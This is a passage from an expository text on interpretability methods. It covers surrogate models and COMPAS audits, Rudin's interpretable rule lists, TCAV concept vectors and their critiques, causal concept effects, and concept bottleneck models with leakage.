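| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copied trees were smaller and more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

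The high fidelity figures may partly reflect accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree even if neither has copied the other. On the promoter data, C4.5 and the network are each right so often that they must agree on at least 75 per cent of cases, and they could agree on up to 93.8 per cent. TREPAN's 85.7 per cent lies within that range, and its figures for protein-coding DNA and votes lie within the corresponding ranges. Heart disease was the only dataset on which TREPAN matched the network more closely than C4.5 possibly could, since the gap in accuracy limits C4.5's agreement to 86.5 per cent. TREPAN's promoter tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network it was supposed to explain.

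The loan example compared a surrogate's fidelity with that of a trivial rule. A stricter test compares it with the fidelity of a model trained without the classifier's answers, such as C4.5's tree. If the two scores are close, the surrogate may have learned about the task but little about the classifier.

### Agreement without shared reasons

A surrogate can have high fidelity without using any of the features that the classifier relies on, if its own features are correlated with them. Suppose a court's program flags all defendants under 25 and only them, and that 95 per cent of these defendants live with their parents, while 95 per cent of older defendants do not. The rule "flag anyone who lives with their parents" then has a fidelity of 95 per cent. A 40-year-old who read this rule might move out of his parents' home to avoid being flagged, though the program would not have flagged him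 anyway.

The rule matches the program only because the two features go together in this court's records. In a town where younger defendants make up 40 per cent of all defendants and only half of them live with their parents, the rule's fidelity would fall to 77 per cent, even though the program would be the same. An auditor with access to the program could change one feature at a time and see that the program does not use the rule, but an auditor with only a table of scores could not.

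Errors on rare cases hardly lower a surrogate's average fidelity. In ProPublica's data, about 3 per cent of defendants are between 18 and 20 years old and 0.5 per cent are over 70. A surrogate could disagree with the model on all of them and still have a fidelity of about 96.5 per cent. Reporting fidelity separately for each leaf of a surrogate tree would help, if enough cases reach the leaf.

Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the classifier 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and a user who can't tell which people those are can't trust it for anyone. This is too strict when the user can run both the classifier and the model that approximates it on the same person and see whether their outputs agree. The more serious problem is that the two models may agree for different reasons, which this comparison doesn't show.

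### Comparing the scores with outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, tried to learn more from a fixed table by fitting two models to it, one to predict the risk scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Both models are sums of curves, one for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features where needed. Because the two models have the same form and use the same data, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's and see where the scores assign more or less risk than the outcomes support.

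The method worked on two scores whose inputs were known. The first was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It assigns 3, 1 and 1 points to three circumstances, and the model of the scores recovered those numbers and assigned zero to everything else. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. Given 16 features, the model gave weight to the eight that the police said they used and none to the eight they said they did not use, including race and sex.

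On COMPAS, the two models showed closely matching effects for prior offences but different effects for race and sex. The scores implied more risk for Black defendants and for women, and less for white defendants, than the outcomes did. However, Tan, Caruana and colleagues point out that the outcomes may reflect historical discrimination against Black people, which makes them a questionable standard.

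They also devised a test for missing features. If the score uses useful information that the auditor lacks, both models should make their largest errors on the same people. This happened with ProPublica's data, which probably lacks something important that COMPAS uses. The successful checks on the New York and Chicago scores support the COMPAS results less strongly, because in those cases the auditors had the features that mattered.

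Missing features may also explain a conflict between the two reconstructions. In the model that Tan and Caruana's team fitted to the scores, 18- and 19-year-olds have a low risk, whereas in Rudin and colleagues' age curve the youngest defendants have the highest risk. Rudin's team thinks the other team probably chose the right type of model, but that its age curve also picked up the effects of questionnaire answers that vary with age and were missing from the data. Rudin's team tried to avoid this by using only the lowest score at each age, which relies on assumptions they could not fully check.

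### Using the simple model outright

Rudin's solution is to stop explaining such scores and replace them. Her example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
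4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm found this list in the Broward County data. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point for CORELS to include it. CORELS learned the list from arrests, not from COMPAS scores, so the list is not a surrogate and can't explain why COMPAS gave anyone a particular score.

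Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error in Broward County. Matching COMPAS does not require high accuracy. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about roughly 65 per cent of defendants if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55 per cent. But Rudin also cites studies in which complex machine-learning models predicted reoffending no better than simple ones. The match with COMPAS rests on one county's records, and Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* against using these data as a routine benchmark without regard to the complexities of criminal justice.

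A published rule also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Rudin assumes that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries and calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, counters in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. With 26 entries and the same error rate, about 23 per cent of violence scores would still involve a mistake.

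Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He could not show that the error had affected his score, so he could not get the decision changed. A surrogate model that closely matched COMPAS on average would hardly have helped him, since he needed to know exactly how his own score was calculated.

The COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is expected to take into account separately. But a judge who doesn't know how many points age or past offences contributed can't easily decide how much the charge should add. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court permitted the use of COMPAS partly because judges were free to disregard the score. Rudin and colleagues reply that a judge who can't see how the score works can do little except accept it roughly as it stands or ignore it.

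A published rule can still be unfair. Rudin and her co-authors tested the rule "predict arrest for anyone aged 24 or under" and found that, like COMPAS, it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, though the gap was smaller. The cause is easy to see because the rule uses only age, and Black defendants in the data are younger on average. People can then debate whether courts should use age at all, rather than what a secret formula contains.

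Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. COMPAS is an unusual case because she believes it would be interpretable if the company published it. Publication alone might therefore settle much of the dispute about how it works.

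### Surrogates as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) defends surrogates as idealisations, which can be useful without being true in every respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to scientific models, which can be useful in the same way.

The success of this defence depends on which of the surrogate's features people attribute to the classifier. ProPublica's regression matches a pattern in the COMPAS scores, which is enough to show whether Black defendants tended to score higher than white defendants with similar recorded histories. Its coefficient for race does not establish whether the formula uses race, and the company's statement suggests that the formula does not.

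A surrogate can also do more than explain one decision. Mittelstadt and his co-authors note that people can use a surrogate known to be reliable to explore their own "what if" questions without further help. *Annexe 3*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends surrogates for diagnosing and improving a model, including exposing bias. It suggests reporting R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and warns that a surrogate simple enough to understand will often miss interactions between features.

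These uses suit developers, who can test a surrogate's suggestion on the original model before acting on it. A defendant usually can't do this. He also has to trust whoever supplies the explanation, because developers can build models that yield misleading explanations.

### Where simple models fall short

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of prior offences. On one such project, predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results led to larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

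Even on tabular data, a simple model has to be well built to match a complex one. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, neural networks beat the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 on all four datasets, by between 3 and 13.5 percentage points. Rudin responds that algorithms like C4.5 often miss the best tree because they choose one split at a time. Finding the best small model is computationally hard, but Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

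Rudin's remedy is harder to apply to language. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with Rudin that after-the-fact explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, but argues that her remedy no longer fits many institutions because a decision tree can't replace a large language model. Leonelli doesn't measure this, but the claim is hard to dispute for work such as reading a benefit claimant's letters. Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from the text and a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that experts specify in advance, to reach a decision from those facts. Anyone could then inspect and challenge how the network reached its decision. The extraction would remain opaque, and Leonelli concedes that reliably translating free text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

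## An eye-disease classifier tested for human concepts

Rudin's short rules are readable because their inputs, such as age and number of prior offences, already mean something to people. A photograph of the retina is made of pixels, but doctors describe it by signs such as microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to test whether a trained network's scores respond to such signs. They tried the method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight.

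The network gives each photograph a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors grade by looking for signs of the disease, and different signs are prominent at different levels. For each sign and level, TCAV calculates the share of photographs at that level whose score for the level would rise if the network's activations moved slightly towards the sign.

At level 4, signs that doctors associate with that level scored high, and an unrelated sign scored low. At level 1, which is mild disease, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, the paper's label for a category of aneurysms more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 photographs as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

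The HMA result is consistent with the grading errors, as Kim and colleagues say, but it doesn't explain them. A high value at level 1 means moving towards HMA raises the level 1 score. To push photographs into level 2, HMA would have to raise the level 2 score by more, and TCAV can't show this because it records only the direction of each change, not its size. HMA might also have a high value at level 1 simply because any aneurysm distinguishes a diseased eye from a healthy one.

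### How TCAV works

The method has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, along with a set of random images. For some everyday concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear separator to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples, is the concept activation vector v.
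4. For each image in the class of interest, calculate how fast the class score changes as the activations move along v.
5. Report the share of images for which this change is positive.

If h turns an input into activations and g turns those activations into the score for class k, the last two steps are

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

TCAV = (number of inputs in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

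Nobody has to retrain the network, and the concept need not be one of its classes.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the separator gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table lists the gradient of the class score for five photographs. The last column repeats the calculation with v turned by about 7 degrees, a vector that a different set of random images might have produced.

| Photograph | Gradient | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) | S with v = (0.5, 0.87) |
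|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.37 |
| C | (1, −0.7) | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.62 |
| E | (3, −2) | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the first vector, photograph C counts as much as photograph A, although C's score hardly changes. With the second, C and E switch sign and the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Since 0.5 is neutral, the concept appears to favour the class in the first run and count against it in the second.

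Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. On a standard image network, the test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" appeared important for zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes another version of the test, which compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors.

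A significant result shows that the score is repeatable, but the vector may still represent something other than its label. To check this, Kim and colleagues sorted images by how closely their activations matched a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because chief executives tend to wear suits and ties in photographs.

### Networks trained on false captions

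Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with saliency maps on networks for which they could estimate the right explanation. They wrote the class name as a caption on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a fixed probability of replacing it with a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different probability, including zero, and tested them on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had been relying on the picture.

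For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the picture became more important as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

The researchers then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the same thing from saliency maps. They used the networks with the most and least reliable captions, and two types of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each participant judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In every task, the participant looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales and their own confidence on a five-point scale.

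Participants identified the more important of the two concepts only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no significant difference or favoured the wrong concept. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led them to the right answer, the other type did not.

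The task should have suited saliency maps, because the caption and the pictured object were in different places and a map only had to show where the network's evidence was. However, the comparison was uneven, because the researchers chose the two concepts for TCAV to test and read its scores themselves, while nobody asked the participants to judge a network from TCAV scores. The right answer was also approximate, since a network that can classify accurately from the picture alone might still use a caption when there is one.

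### Encoded or used

If a separator can detect microaneurysms in a network's activations, the network encodes them, but its later layers may ignore them when grading the eye. TCAV's fourth step is meant to test whether the network uses them, by measuring how the score changes when the activations move along the concept's vector. If the vector also points towards something else that the network uses, the measured effect reflects both.

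In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) used pictures of a single coloured bar to demonstrate the problem. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and varied how strongly colour was associated with orientation. Because they generated the pictures, they could change only a bar's colour and see how much the output changed.

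| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The two measures have different scales, so a TCAV score of 0.96 isn't necessarily wrong when the effect is 0.47. But TCAV gave the maximum score both to a network that didn't use colour and to one that relied on it heavily. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class caused this. If most of the green examples are vertical, a vector meant to represent "green" can partly represent "vertical". Counting only the direction of change may make this worse, since a negligible effect counts in full if it has the same sign for every image.

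Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found similar errors on medical images. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never contained a microscope lens artefact. They then inserted the lens into a growing share of the melanoma photographs used to audit the classifier, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens, yet a linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be read from the activations, gave the lens up to 12 per cent of the total importance of 18 concepts and classes. Scores based on concept vectors also stayed high.

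Their alternative, ICON, splits the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the class and an unexplained remainder. When concepts overlap, it assigns the overlap to whichever contributes most. ICON attributed less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. It did detect the lens in the early layers, as expected, because the lens was in the photographs. In a second classifier, which the researchers had trained to rely on the lens, the lens's share remained large through to the output.

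ICON also gave a useful clue to how a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans. The network was 60.0 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to the person's sex, while the probe also pointed to body mass index and past addiction. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, which is good evidence that the original network had relied mostly on sex.

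ICON still makes substantial errors. In simulations with known answers, its error at two inner layers was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven alternatives scored 0.52 and 0.39. Crediting shared variation to the strongest concept reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the network uses. ICON also measures only correlations, so Rane and colleagues recommend testing the concepts it identifies by other means.

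### When the separator points the wrong way

A separator can give a misleading direction even when its examples are correctly labelled. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the separator's purpose, which is to tell two groups apart. The best direction for doing so may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Another layer has two activations. Without the sign, a photograph produces (n, n), where n varies widely between photographs. The sign adds 1 to the first activation, giving (n + 1, n). The best separator subtracts the second activation from the first, because the difference is always 0 without the sign and 1 with it. The resulting vector is about (0.71, −0.71). If the class score is minus the second activation, its derivative along this vector is 0.71 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1.0. But the sign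 has no effect on the class score, because it changes only the first activation.

Pahde and his co-authors instead subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. In this example, that gives (1, 0) and the correct derivative, zero. They tested the method on skin photographs, hand X-rays and synthetic birds, using concepts they could insert or remove. The average-based vectors were closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, although the ordinary vectors separated the two groups better.

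Averages still include any other difference between the two sets of images. Rane and colleagues tested a vector of this type on a timestamp that appeared in no training photograph but was correlated with the lens in the audit data. This vector gave the timestamp about 9 per cent of the total importance, while the ordinary vector's figure ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent.

### The choice of examples and layer

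TCAV's results can depend heavily on which example images the user chooses. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two standard collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene-recognition network. For each of 32 concepts found in both, they computed a vector from each collection and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.078, even though vectors from both collections could detect their concepts reasonably well.

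Two other methods had the same problem. One predicts the network's output from the concepts in an image. With ADE20k, it explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and with Pascal by plaything and road. The other assigns concepts to individual units of the network, and 60 of 123 units received very different labels depending on the dataset. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but concede that few suitable datasets exist.

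Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the images without the concept substantially altered what a vector meant in a melanoma classifier. They also showed that a vector can encode a concept's position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left", so a retinal sign that usually appears in one part of the example photographs could produce a vector tied to that part.

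Results also depend on the layer. Kim and colleagues found that separators recognised colours well throughout a network, but recognised objects better in later layers. Nicolson and colleagues show that vectors for the same concept at two layers generally affect the rest of the network differently, so TCAV scores from different layers may disagree. For people who use TCAV, they recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping where in the image a vector responds. Researchers can also use the dependence on position to test whether a network treats stripes on the left and right alike.

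The random images are another source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of a concept vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as they added images, which surprised them. They attribute this mainly to borderline inputs like photograph C in the table, whose contribution can switch between 0 and 1 no matter how precise the vector is. Averaging the score over several runs does reduce its variance, so they recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among many runs of modest size.

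Another option is to change the score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on concept-based explanations, describes a version that averages the derivatives instead of counting the positive ones. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a smooth function. One setting gives a calibrated probability that the concept raises the output. These changes make the score steadier, but it will still be wrong if the examples confuse two concepts.

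### Concepts that are hard to recognise

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises the objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this was plausible by training simple models to recognise the concepts from another network's activations. On their accuracy scale, the median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. All five main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were harder to recognise than bathrooms. A network may still use a rough cue related to showers, but it seems unlikely to recognise showers reliably and then infer the room from them.

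In a user study, 125 people on Mechanical Turk used explanations made of weighted concepts. The participants marked which concepts were present in an image, saw the resulting scores for four classes and guessed which class the network had chosen. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
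| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | none asked for | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, without improving their guesses. Even the shortest list was barely better than example images. Participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, where longer explanations matched the network more often. Most (82 per cent) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest using at most 32 concepts, whereas existing methods used hundreds or more.

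The limit applies mainly to lay users. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations. Eye doctors are trained to recognise retinal signs, so they may not have the trouble these participants had with everyday objects.

### Changing the concept and watching the output

The colour experiment suggests a more direct approach, which is to change the concept in the image and run the classifier again. Goyal and colleagues define a concept's causal effect as

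CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image. This differs from selecting images that already contain it. If most photographs of bicycles also contain cars, a bicycle classifier will give higher scores to photographs with cars on average, whether or not it uses cars. Editing the cars out would show whether they matter.

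Pairs of images that differ only in the concept are easy to make for coloured bars. For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce them. One version creates both images from scratch, and another starts from a real image and generates its counterpart. On the bars whose true effect was 0.39, the first version estimated 0.44 and the second 0.04. On photographs into which the researchers had pasted an object, the true effect was 0.604 and the estimates were 0.543 and 0.262. The first version came much closer to the true effect than TCAV's correlations could, but the second shows that a generative model can miss most of a real effect.

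The approach relies on assumptions that data alone can't confirm. It must be possible to change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Hidden common causes must not distort the results much, and the generative model must have learned to separate the concept from everything that usually accompanies it. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks: changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless dummy concept should have almost none. A method that fails either check is probably wrong, but passing both doesn't rule out errors.

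In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) add a model of how concepts affect one another. In their example, making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. They measure the probability of sufficiency, the probability that changing a concept would change the classifier's decision. For a classifier that judged whether people in celebrity photographs were young, giving "young" people grey hair changed the decision to "old" with probability 0.318, while adding glasses did so with probability 0.002. The effect of grey hair was stronger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181).

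Bjøru and colleagues also compared their measure, the probability of sufficiency, with TCAV on a classifier that judged attractiveness. For women it had judged unattractive, adding arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 but a probability of sufficiency of 0.034. Both could be right, because a change can raise nearly everyone's score without moving many people's scores past the threshold. The results for men are harder to reconcile. The probability of changing the decision to "attractive" was 0.214 for removing arched eyebrows and 0.003 for adding them, whereas the TCAV scores were 0.011 for removal and 0.977 for addition. The two probabilities concern different men, those who had arched eyebrows and those who did not, but the researchers suggest that correlated concepts may have influenced TCAV.

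The researchers' figures depend on their causal model. Adding make-up changed the decision to "attractive" with a probability of 0.410 if make-up could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if it could not. They built the causal model with some help from a language model, and concede that its link from gender to smiling may not be truly causal. They also assume that the chosen concepts are independent of everything else in the image. They checked the altered photographs only by eye, and acknowledge that poor-quality images of some grey-haired faces may have contributed to the changed decisions.

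A causal test of the retinal network would need pairs of photographs that differ only in HMA. In the patients' photographs used to train a generative model, HMA would mostly appear with other signs of level 2 disease, so the model might add or remove all these signs at once. The test then couldn't separate the effect of HMA from that of the other signs. But an eye doctor could notice many such mistakes in the altered photographs, which nobody can do by looking at a concept vector.

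## Bird and skin-lesion classifiers rebuilt on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in from the start, whereas concept vectors test a finished network for concepts that nobody trained it to use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to identify birds and to grade knee arthritis. The first part of the bird model, g, turns a photograph into scores for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part, f, picks one of 200 species from those scores alone. The knee model grades an X-ray from ten signs that radiologists use, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

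The model computes its prediction only from the concept scores, so a user can change one score, run f again and see exactly how the prediction changes. This shows whether the model uses that score, which TCAV could not reliably show. It doesn't show whether the score for "black wings" measures black wings. Like any explanation of a model, it also doesn't show cause and effect in the patient.

### Three ways to train the two parts

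Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true attributes, while g separately learns to predict the attributes from photographs.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, minimising the sum over all training examples of L_Y + λ·L_C.

Here L_Y penalises errors in the final prediction, L_C penalises errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. When λ is zero, the joint model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

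| Training | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes | Knees: error in grade (scale 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The ordinary network has no attribute scores, so its 9.3 per cent attribute error rate comes from linear separators trained on its activations, like those used in TCAV. These separators made nearly three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues conclude that developers who know which concepts matter should train models on them instead of hoping to find them afterwards.

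On the X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. A simplified analysis suggests why. For linear regression with plenty of data, the independent model's excess error (the part due to limited training data) is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times that of a model without concepts. Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input features, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and the final labels. With 100 input features for every concept and labels nine times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is about 0.11. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and easier to label reliably than the class itself.

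Bottleneck models can also reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds, the flaw in the wolf and husky classifier. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models still misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share each attribute, so a given wing colour appeared against many backgrounds during training. The researchers don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to produce the same improvement.

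### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the bone-spur score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in knee grades from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird classifier, each correction fixed a whole group of related attributes, such as all those describing wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected.

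The bird results are optimistic because each "correction" gave the model a strong hint about the right answer. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. A correction therefore supplied what is typical of the species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different. The X-ray results are more convincing because the labels describe individual images. But no radiologist took part, and Koh and colleagues say that proving a benefit to radiologists would require studies with people.

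How much it helps to correct the predicted concepts depends on how the model was trained. When all ten knee concepts were corrected, the independent model had the lowest error because its second part had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, because the second part relied on something in the scores other than the signs they were supposed to represent.

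### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the class beyond the concept's meaning. Suppose a model scores "black wings" at 0.90 for crows and 0.95 for ravens. Both scores mean that the wings are black, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. Someone reading the explanation would see only that black wings counted in favour of "raven".

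Leakage also grows with the number of concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which models with random words as "concepts" matched the accuracy of models with real ones. To see how this is possible, suppose a network's last layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a bottleneck turns them into two scores, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. Half the sum of the scores is a₁, and half their difference is a₂. The second part of the model can therefore recover all the information in the last layer, even if the scores are named "pizza" and "violin". With n activations, n independent scores are enough, and in practice about half that number may do.

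The concept labels used in training can also leak the class. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and looks for it only in images of those classes. De Santis and colleagues gave this method random concept names such as "bird pizza". It still nearly matched the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision, because a concept labelled only in photographs of one species identifies that species. When they instead labelled every photograph for every concept, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names.

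### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Koh and colleagues needed people to choose and label the concepts. Later methods used language models to list concepts, but a list written in advance may omit concepts the task requires or include ones that a photograph can't show. One list for skin lesions included "warm to the touch". De Santis and colleagues therefore take the concepts from a network that already performs the task. Their method, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), has four steps.

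**Finding units.** For each training image, the original network computes activations a. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a list of units h and then rebuilds them as â:

h = ReLU(W_E·(a − b) + b_E)

â = W_D·h + b

The matrices W and the constants b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises the average over all images of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the units' values multiplied by λ, which penalizes keeping many units active. Suppose λ is 0.1. Rebuilding an image's activations from three units with values 2, 1 and 1 and an error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.9. Using ten units with a value of 1 each and an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 1.1, so training favors the first solution. On the bird photographs, an average of about eight of the 512 units were active per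 image. De Santis and colleagues then discard units that are rarely active and contribute almost nothing to the network's performance.

GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, writes a short description of what each unit responds to. It receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. The description may not include a class name. The researchers merge units whose descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

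GPT-4.1 marks each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. The researchers don't use the units themselves as the bottleneck, because a unit's name is only a guess about what the unit does.

**Training the new model.** As in Koh and colleagues' sequential training, a new layer first learns to predict these labels from the original network's activations. A final layer then learns to predict the class from a weighted sum of the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

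The method produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Labelling cost about $0.14 per concept. Images were judged by GPT-4.1 in batches of 25 to save money, and its answers matched human labels for bird attributes 69 per cent of the time. Judging one image at a time raised this to 74 per cent but would have cost about $9,250 for ImageNet instead of $370. The human labels are unreliable, so these percentages probably understate how good the labelling was, but many concepts could still fail to match their names.

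### The number of contributing concepts

Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing bottleneck models, because leakage lets a model raise its accuracy by using more concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of contributing concepts. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class. To count the contributing concepts, they ignore the contributions' signs and find how many of the largest are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total, then average this count over all images and classes.

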